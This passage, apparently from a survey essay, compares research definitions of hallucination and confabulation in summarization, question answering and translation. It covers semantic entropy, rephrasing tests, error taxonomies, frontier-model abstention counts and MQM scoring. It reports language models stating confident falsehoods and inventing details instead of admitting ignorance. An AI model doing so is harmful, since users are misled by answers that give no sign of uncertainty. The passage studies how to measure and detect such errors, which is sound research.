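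Cao and colleagues checked every name, place, date and number in 800 summaries that a later model, BART, wrote of BBC articles from the same collection. There were 2,838 of these details, and the articles supported about two-thirds. Of the rest, 441 were extrinsic and true, 421 were extrinsic and either false or impossible to verify, and 55 were intrinsic. About half of the extrinsic additions were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found that less than a tenth were.

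The newer model may explain part of the gap, but the two teams also judged different units. Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole, so a single false detail made it false. One system correctly dated the London election to 2016, a year that the Goldsmith article doesn't mention, but its summary counted as false because it also named the candidate "Zac Goldwin". Cao and colleagues would have counted the year as a true addition and the name as a false one.

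True additions are often related to the source even when they don't appear in it. Cao and colleagues compared the probability a model gives a name when it sees only the rest of the summary with the probability it gives when it also sees the article. They assumed that the article would do little to raise the probability of a false name. Seeing "Mr Juncker", however, should make "Jean-Claude" much more likely, even though the article doesn't contain that name. A classifier based mainly on these two probabilities correctly judged whether a name or number was true in 91% of cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the words appeared in the article.

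Cao and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are not always undesirable, and Maynez and colleagues had already taken a similar position. Both groups accept a hallucination if it is true and improves the summary. They use the term to describe how a summary relates to its source, not necessarily to criticize the summary. Other researchers use extra labels to separate kinds of hallucination. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) counts "a city of the United Kingdom", added as a description of Belfast, as a factual hallucination and "a city in America" as a non-factual one. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) label additions that readers find acceptable "benign" and disputed cases "questionable". They also note that a true statement can contradict its source. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that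 describes water as odorless is a hallucination.

### Sorting errors by the part of the sentence that is wrong

"Unsupported" covers very different kinds of mistakes, and several teams have tried to sort them. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) use seven types based on linguistic theory. They illustrate them with the Ebola vaccine text that Ji and colleagues later reused. Besides the vaccine's approval in 2019, the text mentions the 2014 outbreak and explains that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and then run clinical trials. It adds that scientists say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although trials have begun.

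The first two columns below follow Pagnoni and colleagues, with some examples reworded. The third column gives each mistake's apparent origin, which is not part of their scheme.

| Type | Faulty summary | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine | The verb "approved", reversed |
| Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | The other vaccine in the text |
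| Circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 | The year of the outbreak |
| Coreference | "They say" a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, with no earlier mention of who "they" are | The scientists, left out |
| Discourse link | Scientists run human trials and then sequence the DNA | The right steps in the wrong order |
| Out of article | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | None for China |
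| Grammatical | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" | Pieces of two sentences |

Most of these are slips, in the sense that a reader who has the text can see what went wrong. Only the statement about China is an invention, and Pagnoni and colleagues equate its type, "out of article", with extrinsic hallucination. But the other types identify which part of the sentence is wrong, not where the wrong part came from. If the summary dated the approval to 2021, a year that appears nowhere in the text, the mistake would fit the descriptions of both a circumstance error and an out-of-article error. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) combines the scheme with the findings of Cao and colleagues by dividing out-of-article statements into factual and non-factual ones.

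Pagnoni and colleagues had crowd workers apply the scheme to every sentence of 2,250 machine summaries. Of the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 43% had at least one error, most often a wrong entity or an unclear reference. Of the summaries of BBC articles, 92% had at least one, most often an out-of-article statement or a wrong entity. The two sets came from partly different systems, but both included a design that can copy words directly from the source. Errors appeared in 26% of its CNN and Daily Mail summaries and in more than 96% of its BBC summaries. The researchers suggest that it did well on the CNN and Daily Mail articles because it could copy long passages from them, often whole sentences. A one-sentence BBC introduction offers much less opportunity to copy.

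### One definition for every task

There have been several attempts to bring these schemes together. For text generated from data, van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, proposes a logic-based synthesis of the existing classifications of hallucination and omission. The unified definition by Liu and colleagues covers every task, including translation, question answering and the actions of AI agents. It requires a tester to specify three things:

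- The *reference world*, *W*, determines what is true for the purposes of the test. It consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of the interaction, and rules about which combinations are allowed. For a summary, the states are usually the facts in the document.
- The *view function*, *V*, selects the part of that world that is relevant to the input and that the model can see.
- The *conflict policy*, *P*, determines which source prevails when two disagree.

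The tester then breaks the output *y* into its individual claims, *C(y)*. For an input *x*, a truth function *T* gives each claim *c* one of three values: true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an article about a fictional company, TechCorp. In the article, TechCorp reported quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed the shortfall on supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia, and the share price fell 8%. In the model's summary, TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and Smith praised its strong performance despite supply chain challenges.

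The reference world is the article, the model can see all of it, and the conflict policy excludes outside knowledge. The revenue figure is true. The claim that TechCorp exceeded expectations is false, because TechCorp missed them, according to the article. Liu and colleagues also mark the praise as false, because it conflicts with Smith's explanation of a shortfall. They class both claims as intrinsic hallucinations because both contradict the article.

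Suppose the summary also states that TechCorp is headquartered in Ohio, which the article neither supports nor contradicts. Maynez and colleagues would count this as an extrinsic hallucination, whether or not it is true. Under the unified definition, the claim's truth value is unknown, so it doesn't make the summary a hallucination. Liu and colleagues treat a similar claim the same way in an example where a model invents a population of two million for Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film.

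This result depends on Liu and colleagues' stipulation that the article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events". The location of the headquarters is not one of those events, so the article can be complete without it. But if the summary adds that Smith announced a new factory that day, the claim is false, because a complete account would have included the announcement. If the tester deletes "complete" from the stipulation, the factory claim becomes unknown.

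| Claim in the summary | Maynez and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $2.1 billion | Supported | True |
| TechCorp exceeded expectations | Intrinsic hallucination | False, so a hallucination |
| Its headquarters are in Ohio | Extrinsic hallucination | Unknown, so not a hallucination |
| Smith announced a new factory that day | Extrinsic hallucination | False if the article is complete, otherwise unknown |

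Liu and colleagues say their definition subsumes earlier ones. It can reproduce the judgments of Maynez and colleagues, but only if the tester treats anything missing from the document as false. Otherwise, it excludes many of the extrinsic additions that were the most common kind of hallucination in the BBC study.

A companion test by most of the same authors is stricter about unsupported claims. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) ask models about simulated worlds and the state of a computer. For some questions the model has too little information and should reply that it can't tell. The researchers count a definite answer to these as a hallucination failure, which they call "uncertainty overclaim". This can be reconciled with the definition if a definite answer also claims, falsely, that the evidence settles the matter. The same reasoning would then apply to the headquarters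 in Ohio. Readers expect a summary to report what is in the article, so the sentence falsely implies that the article gives the location.

### The cost of a broad definition

Suppose one summary of the TechCorp article gives the revenue as $2.2 billion and another reports that Smith is resigning. The first has a wrong digit and the second has an invented event, but Maynez and colleagues would call both summaries hallucinated. So would Liu and colleagues, if the article is complete.

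The intrinsic/extrinsic distinction doesn't reliably separate such cases. If the summary gives the revenue as $2.3 billion, the system has apparently picked up the analysts' figure, which Maynez and colleagues would class as intrinsic. A figure of $2.2 billion would be closer to the correct one, but it would be extrinsic, like the resignation, because it appears nowhere in the article.

*LongNovel* (2026), a test that uses summaries of novels, names the two kinds of mistake separately. A wrong quantity or age is a "numerical hallucination", while an action or thought with no basis in the novel is an "event fabrication". To make test cases, the researchers insert such mistakes into good summaries and give each result a consistency score. A summary with one or two types of mistake scores 2 and a summary with three types scores 1, whichever types they are. A character's wrong age therefore lowers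 the score as much as an invented murder, and both summaries count as hallucinated. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to yes-or-no labels because some mistakes matter more than others. If the summary of a medical consultation wrongly records that the patient was vomiting, the patient may receive the wrong care, but the same mistake about the patient's wife will probably do no harm.

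Liu and colleagues say they reserve "hallucination" for an inaccurate internal model of the world. They exclude planning errors, in which an agent understands its situation but chooses a poor action. They also distinguish cases in which a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. But their formal test examines only the claims in the output. A model that represented TechCorp's revenue correctly and then wrote the wrong digit would fail just like one that had misunderstood the article. Excluding planning errors also helps little with summaries, which consist almost entirely of claims.

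Liu and colleagues defend the broad definition by arguing that every test of hallucination already relies on some standard of truth, usually an unstated one. If researchers report that a technique reduces hallucinations by 40% without stating the standard, readers can't tell what was reduced or whether to expect the same on another task. The requirement to declare a reference world is meant to prevent this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that testers must still make some choices, such as how to break a text into claims and which of two conflicting sources to trust, and ask only that they do so openly.

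The factory announcement case supports using explicit rules. Two testers who disagree about the summary can trace their disagreement to a single word in the rules, which they could not do if each had labelled it by intuition. But the rules only establish that a claim is false. They show why $2.2 billion and the resignation are both wrong. To distinguish the slip from the invention, a tester needs a second label, based on where the wrong material came from.

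## Language models: confident wrong answers and missing knowledge

When a chatbot answers a question from memory, there is no source text to check the answer against, and comparing it with the facts can't distinguish an ordinary error from a fabrication. In the Nobel Prize example, the records show that the model was wrong to name Haruki Murakami, but not whether it made an ordinary error or invented the answer.

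Researchers who try to separate ordinary error from fabrication ask what the model had learned and how confident its answer sounded. Suppose a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. If its training data ended before the announcement, the answer could only be a guess. If the model names Fosse when the user rewords the question, the wrong answer looks more like a slip. Tone matters because a flat statement that Murakami won gives the reader no reason to check it, whereas "I'm not certain, but it may have been Murakami" does.

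Researchers cannot directly look up what a model has learned. Some examine its internal states, but many question it more than once and infer what it knows from its answers. Two papers from the University of Oxford do this and use the word "confabulation" in almost opposite senses, although Yarin Gal co-authored both.

### Asking the same question again

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes when selecting words. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D, even though its instructions are identical.

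Consistent mistakes don't count as confabulation. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, reason badly in a systematic way, or "lie" in pursuit of a reward. Farquhar and colleagues think these failures have different causes, even if they look the same to the user. Their research group OATML's blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), describes confabulation as making something up for "no reason".

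Counting different answers is a poor test, because a model can word one answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three strings with one meaning. The method of Farquhar and colleagues therefore measures variation in meaning:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, changing only the seed. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Another language model judges whether each of two answers entails the other, given the question, and if so they belong together.
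3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them.

In the simpler of two versions, which performed about as well as the other, *p*ᵢ is the share of the answers that fall into group *i*, and the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose ten answers about sotorasib fall into three groups by meaning, with five, three and two answers. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If all ten differ in meaning, the entropy reaches its maximum of about 2.30 nats.

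The entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, not for each answer. If the group of five named G12C, half of the users would receive a correct answer, and the entropy would still be 1.03. The method measures whether answers are arbitrary, so a tester still needs a reference answer to find out whether they are wrong. The method also has no natural cut-off. When nine answers agree and the tenth differs, the entropy is 0.33, and the definition doesn't specify whether that is arbitrary enough to count as confabulation.

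Farquhar and colleagues avoided choosing a cut-off by measuring how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy computed on the exact wording scored 0.691, a method that had the model judge whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687.

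For longer texts, a program first splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The model then answers those questions afresh. The researchers tested this method on the 150 claims in GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people. It identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer.

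All these scores measure how well the method predicts errors of any kind. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a major part of the errors, because a method designed to catch only arbitrary errors did so well. That may hold for the models they tested, which included LLaMA 2 and Falcon. But they also withheld the passages that accompanied some questions, partly to induce confabulations.

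The grouping step can fail too. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The judge put the year and the full date into separate groups, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation. OATML reports another case in which the judge treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was which of the two is inflamed in encephalitis.

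In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar said that the method would not catch consistent mistakes. He described the most dangerous failures as those in which a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

### Asking it in other words

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, centre their definition of confabulation on consistent mistakes. They first audited 91 papers on text, all with "hallucination" in the title and all from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% defined hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

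Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. Kim and colleagues examined 31 of the papers further. Fourteen of those concluded that fully fixing the errors would take external knowledge or retraining, but most of the fourteen had never checked whether rewording the question would be enough.

They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the new scheme. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. Respondents could choose several dimensions as important for classifying hallucinations. The most common choice, picked by 19, was whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has.

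The audit makes the field look more careless than it was because it includes HalOmi and the study of true additions to BBC summaries. The systems in both studies could not express uncertainty, so a separate category for it would have been empty. Annotators also had a source to check the outputs against.

Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the model didn't say it was unsure. They considered using fluency, as Frieske and Shi do for speech, but language models are now fluent almost all the time, so it would exclude hardly anything. Numerical confidence added little either, because models asked for a percentage gave high figures with their wrong answers and figures near zero when they declined to answer.

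To sort the wrong answers, a tester asks the question again in other words, with other instructions, and with other settings for how randomly the model picks its words. None of the new versions may contain a hint. There are three possible labels:

- *Semantic illusion*: at least one version gets the right answer. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark.
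- *Confabulation*: every version gets a wrong answer, and the model never expresses doubt.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no version gets the right answer, but in at least one the model declines to answer or says that it may be wrong. Kim and colleagues don't count this as hallucination.

One question Farquhar and colleagues used was "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" If a model answers "Spain" instead of "Portugal", a tester might ask which nation in Europe has fado as its national music, or add the instruction "Return a concise answer only." If the model answers "Portugal" to any of these versions, the original mistake was a semantic illusion. If it always names a wrong country, such as Spain, Italy or Greece, the mistake was a confabulation. If it never names Portugal but says at least once that it doesn't know, the label is expressed uncertainty.

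Each label covers a question and all its variants, so it can misdescribe the answer to the original question. A model might reply "Spain" to the original question and to hundreds of variants, but "I don't know" to one. The label would then be expressed uncertainty, although the user who asked the original question received a confident falsehood. If the model instead replies "I don't know" at first and later names Portugal, the formal rules classify this as a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, even if the model never said anything false. Both results conflict with the definition of a hallucination as a confident incorrect response.

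### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

The two Oxford definitions classify only some wrong answers the same way. In the table, the model's answers follow the same pattern whether the tester repeats the fado question or rewords it, and none of them is hedged.

| The model's answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Spain" | Consistent error, not a confabulation | Confabulation |
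| "Spain", "Italy" or "Greece", never "Portugal" | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes "Spain", sometimes "Portugal" | "Spain" is a confabulation | "Spain" is a semantic illusion |

A wrong answer that never changes is therefore not a confabulation under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, but it clearly is under Kim and colleagues' later one. The classifications are reversed in the last row. The sotorasib answers fit that row because the model sometimes gave the right target, so Kim and colleagues would classify Farquhar and colleagues' own example of confabulation as a semantic illusion.

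Both papers link confabulation to missing knowledge, but they expect different signs of it. Farquhar and colleagues expect a model that lacks a fact to vary its answers, because nothing determines which answer it gives. Kim and colleagues expect such a model to miss the right answer however the question is phrased, whether or not its wrong answers vary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two ideas by defining confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent answers. This definition doesn't clearly cover a model that lacks the knowledge but still answers consistently.

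Neither test separates invention from the repetition of learned falsehoods. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in every wording, and the rephrasing test will label the answer a confabulation, though the model only reproduced its training data. But a model that has learned nothing about fado might also say every time that fado comes from Spain, because Spain is the likeliest-sounding answer. Its semantic entropy would be 0, the same as for a model that had read this false claim. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to search the training data.

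### How much one correct answer proves

Kim and colleagues ran the rephrasing test on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with trivia and other short factual questions. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and combined them with three instructions and five randomness settings, for 450 attempts per question. The three instructions asked only for an answer. In a second round, they added a fourth that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know."

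The table gives the share of questions under each label when the researchers used ten paraphrases.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| With "I don't know" allowed | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Adding one sentence that allowed the models to admit ignorance removed almost nine-tenths of the confabulations. The models had learned nothing new, so the label depends heavily on whether a model has permission to admit ignorance. Someone who thinks of fabrication as confident assertion may accept this, because a model that would admit ignorance if allowed is different from one that would still insist on its answer. But the result is harder to reconcile with the claim that confabulation marks missing knowledge, because the models presumably still lacked the answers to most of the questions whose label changed.

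Testing more rewordings can also change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because a correct answer already observed still counts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model can't reach, and the labels as diagnostics that depend on the wordings tested.

They reply that in practice the labels stabilize quickly. Labels from about ten paraphrases agree with those from all 30 at a kappa of roughly 0.8, and the share of confabulations that become semantic illusions levels off at between 18% and 24%. The labels also stay mostly the same when the randomness settings change. Llama produced identical text across settings only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. This is good evidence that twenty more paraphrases of the same sort would change little, though a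 new kind of prompt can still change a great deal, as the "I don't know" instruction did.

A harder objection is that a correct answer may be luck. If a model picked at random from 45 European countries, the chance of naming Portugal at least once in 30 independent attempts would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{44}{45}\right)^{30} \approx 0.49$$

With 450 attempts, at least one success would be almost certain. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat itself, but requiring only one success clearly favours semantic illusion as the number of attempts grows.

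Kim and colleagues don't discuss lucky guesses directly, but they did measure whether the paraphrases made the correct answer more probable. The average effect was near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations. This rules out the suspicion that the paraphrases leaked the answers, but correct answers could still be lucky guesses, because a paraphrase that adds no information may work much like a new random seed.

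The other measurement is accuracy. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the variants and Llama on 13%. A blind guess among 45 countries would be right 2% of the time, so informed guessing explains the typical case better than blind guessing. A model that had learned only that fado comes from southern Europe might choose among six countries and be right 17% of the time. It would have relevant information but not the answer, and the rule would still classify its mistakes as semantic illusions.

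Kim and colleagues define knowledge as accessible if some version of the question elicits it, and they avoid claiming that a model "truly possesses" a fact. Under this definition, a lucky guess counts as accessible knowledge, so the label does not show that the wrong answer was a slip. Testers could require more correct answers than guessing would produce, but they would need to estimate the guessing rate for each question and choose a threshold.

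### Which errors the existing methods catch and correct

Kim and colleagues used the labels to compare 14 recent methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They did not include semantic entropy, but they did include SelfCheckGPT, which also compares repeated answers. Each method received only the original question, without the variants or the labels.

Seven of the methods use an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The table gives their averages, first when the labelling used answer-only instructions and then when it allowed "I don't know". The hallucination score runs from 0 to 1, and the last row is the share of detected errors that the methods corrected.

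| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score | 0.54, then 0.42 | 0.43, then 0.42 | 0.61, then 0.57 |
| Errors missed | 34%, then 50% | 36%, then 36% | 23%, then 31% |
| Detected errors corrected | 4%, then 2% | 30%, then 30% | 0%, then 0.4% |

The clearest result is that these methods corrected almost a third of the semantic illusions they detected but hardly any confabulations. Methods that bring in external knowledge, such as retrieved documents, corrected about 20% of confabulations, still a smaller share than for semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often did not contain the missing fact.

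The gap may follow partly from the definitions, since confabulations are defined as the errors that rewording doesn't fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the rewordings and that the gap also appears in methods that don't reword anything. Their reply is fair but partial, because a question counts as a semantic illusion when a small change can bring out the right answer. Almost any method that disturbs the model's answer is therefore more likely to correct a semantic illusion than a confabulation. The label still predicts which errors are easy to fix, whether or not it identifies inventions.

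The evidence on detection is weaker. Across all 14 methods, detection was 6% lower for confabulations than for semantic illusions with answer-only labelling, but the seven uncertainty-based methods missed slightly fewer confabulations. Their miss rates for confabulations also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 points in the first round and 34 in the second, so even the rise from 34% to 50% is uncertain. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read the model's internal states did best on confabulations.

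Kim and colleagues also conclude that hallucination detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, which isn't hallucination. Their labelling rules undercut this conclusion. Allowing "I don't know" raised the share of expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32% of the questions, and nearly all of the increase came from questions previously labelled as confabulations. By definition, the model had given confident wrong answers to the original wording of those questions, and the detectors saw only that wording, so a detector that flagged them was right to do so. The criticism of detectors is stronger for the first round, where expressed uncertainty also scored highest, but that category covers only 2% of the questions in that round.

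### Other meanings of "confabulation"

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder use "confabulation" to mean invented facts about entities missing from a model's knowledge. Kim and colleagues use the word in a similar sense, but Ardoin and colleagues choose questions on which the model should lack knowledge, so they don't need to infer the gap from rewordings.

Sui and colleagues describe confabulation as a "narrative impulse" to work the available information into a consistent story, filling gaps with plausible fictional details. Their classifier, trained to recognise stories, scored hallucinated replies higher than truthful ones in three dialogue collections. The averages in FaithDial were 0.62 and 0.52, but people wrote those replies. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies, the averages were much closer, at 0.66 and 0.64, so the evidence that language models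 in particular turn to storytelling is weak.

Sui and colleagues also mention a usage in which a model confabulates when its answer differs from what its internal states represent as true. In that usage the model has the relevant knowledge, whereas Kim and colleagues define a confabulation as an error a model makes when it lacks the knowledge or cannot access it.

*The Character of Confabulation* goes back to the clinic. In 1987 Kopelman studied patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder, and with Alzheimer's disease. He distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which is confident, elaborate and coherent, from provoked confabulation, the briefer wrong answers that patients give to direct questions. *The Character of Confabulation* (2026) turns this into three measurements:

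- the entropy of the model's word choices, as a stand-in for how confidently it delivers the answer;
- the amount of elaboration, as a stand-in for storytelling;
- the gap between the confidence the model reports and its actual confidence, as a stand-in for failed self-monitoring.

The researchers applied these to 200 responses to trivia questions from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with and without its step-by-step reasoning. The resulting six categories agreed with human labels on 50 examples (kappa 0.71). Without reasoning, the model refused to answer 69% of the time and was right 3% of the time. With reasoning, it attempted every question and accuracy rose to 17%, but 66% of its responses were confabulations (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked).

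Accuracy alone would hide most of the model's change from usually declining to answer to usually inventing an answer. The clinical labels fit less well. Every trivia item is a direct question, so all the wrong answers were provoked in Kopelman's sense. The measurements separate firm, elaborate answers from short ones. Readers may well notice this difference in style, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned the fact. In this scheme, low entropy within an answer is a sign of spontaneous confabulation, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use high entropy across answers as the sign of confabulation.

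### Counting hallucinations in frontier models

The models that Kim and colleagues tested are far smaller than those most people now use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one recent frontier model, reports the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions on closed-book factual questions, which a model must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error, and higher than that of every other Claude model.

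A net score, such as the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, can hide a trade-off between knowledge and restraint. A model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions scores 40. A model with 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions gets the same score, although it misleads its users twice as often. Reporting the three counts separately shows this difference. It also distinguishes admitted ignorance from error, as Kim and colleagues recommend, but it still counts ordinary errors and fabrications together as wrong answers.

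Anthropic also distinguishes between kinds of hallucination. Its system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has separate sections on factual hallucinations, false premises and input hallucinations.

Even the strongest models can recall facts well and still answer wrongly when they don't know. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 had the best factual recall of any model on the AA-Omniscience test but ranked only 15th on the part that measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have refused or admitted ignorance.

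Many of the 3,000 questions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) concern things a model can't have learned, such as invented people, events after its training ended, and details missing from a document it receives, so the researchers don't have to guess whether it has learned them. Like the recordings without speech, these questions yield clear cases of fabrication but don't help with ordinary questions. Others concern real but very obscure facts. The researchers sort each response as an abstention, a hedged answer, or an unhedged answer that is right or wrong. They cite the statistical argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests reward confident guessing when they penalise abstention as heavily as error.

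Şenol and colleagues' combined score for restraint and for confidence that matches accuracy ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models. Nearly all the models could extract facts from a document almost perfectly, so differences in reading ability don't explain the range. The researchers excluded every response that the provider reported had used step-by-step reasoning, so the scores may not apply to models that reason before they answer. Turning reasoning on in the small DeepSeek model was enough to replace refusals with confabulations.

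## Fabrication as the far end of ordinary error

On the severity view, fabrication differs from ordinary error only in degree, and "hallucination" is a name for the worst outputs. Other views distinguish fabrication by a missing link to the source, missing support or missing knowledge. Raunak and colleagues suggest the severity view for translation, and Frieske and Shi suggest it for speech, although Frieske and Shi also require a missing link to the source.

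The intermediate cases are the best argument for this view. Translating "Nuremberg" as "Munich" gets one word wrong. When a complaint about ticket prices becomes a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, the translation keeps the city and little else. The sentence about the friendly staff keeps nothing from its source. Other translations could fall between these, and it is hard to say at which one an error becomes an invention.

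Frieske and Shi's detection method also relies on graded scores. It combines scores for similarity in meaning, word error rate and fluency, and reports a hallucination if all three pass thresholds that the researchers have to choose. Mishearings usually have moderate or high similarity in meaning, and hallucinations have the lowest. Changing a threshold slightly would reclassify the transcripts near it.

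But a gradual series can contain more than one kind of thing. Water can be more or less salty, and salt is still a different substance from water. Similarly, a translation may contain anything from one invented word to nothing but invented words. Such translations differ in how much the system invented, which doesn't necessarily mean that slips gradually become inventions.

### Grading errors with MQM

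Translation researchers have a method for grading errors, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of EU research projects in the 2010s. Annotators mark each error in a translation with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Testers can choose their own categories and weights. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out a version for general use and tried it on human and machine translations of news from English into German and from Chinese into English.

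Three professional translators rated each segment, usually a sentence, with the whole document in view. They highlighted up to five errors per segment and chose a category for each, such as mistranslation, addition, omission or grammar. They also chose one of three severities:

- A *major* error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. It costs 5 points.
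- A *minor* error is one that readers would notice but that wouldn't mislead them. It costs 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation.
- A *neutral* remark records the annotator's preference and costs nothing.

The points add up to a score between 0 (perfect) and 25 (worst), which is averaged over the annotators. Suppose a German sentence means "The trade fair in Nuremberg opens on Tuesday" and the translation is "The trade fair in Munich open on Tuesday". The wrong city is a major error and the missing "s" a minor one, so the translation scores 5 + 1 = 6. If the output is "The staff were very friendly and helpful", the annotator gives it the special label *non-translation*, which scores 25.

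These weights are conventions. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. Nobody measured how much worse a major error is for a reader. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a version from the translation company Unbabel, which adds a "critical" level and uses weights of 1, 5 and 10. Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because its meaning depends on the application and they expected the distinction between major and critical errors to be highly subjective. This is a difficulty for the severity view, which puts the boundary of fabrication somewhere near the critical end of the scale.

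Freitag and colleagues also had people rate the translations on a scale from 6, for perfect meaning and grammar, down to 0, for output that has lost nearly all the information in the source. This is the plainest form of the severity view, since the sentence about the staff and a string of random words would both get 0. The ratings depended a good deal on who gave them. For English to German, crowd workers gave the best human translation an average of 5.31 and the weakest machine system 4.85, while professional translators gave them 5.16 and 3.32.

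### Whether "non-translation" is a separate kind

Freitag and colleagues added the non-translation label after a pilot run. Annotators use it when they cannot reliably identify distinct errors because the text is "too badly garbled or is unrelated to the source". The label covers the whole segment, and an annotator who chooses it cannot mark any other error there.

The score puts such output on the same scale as ordinary errors. A non-translation scores 25, the same as five major errors, so a sentence with the wrong city, day, price, name and verb can also score 25, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell the two apart.

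Annotators, however, have to treat the two sentences differently. To grade the Munich sentence, an annotator compares it with the source and decides how much each mistake matters. The sentence about the staff can't be graded this way, because no word in it is a bad translation of any particular German word. The annotator has to decide whether it contains separate errors at all, which is much the same as deciding whether the output is detached from the source. Annotators therefore have to judge what kind of error an output is, as well as how severe, to place it at the far end of the severity scale.

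That judgment doesn't separate fabrication from ordinary error, though. The label covers garbled text, which Dale and colleagues removed from HalOmi, as well as fluent but unrelated text. It also excludes most partial inventions. If an accurate translation ends with an invented clause, the annotator marks an *addition*, defined as information not present in the source, and decides whether it is major or minor.

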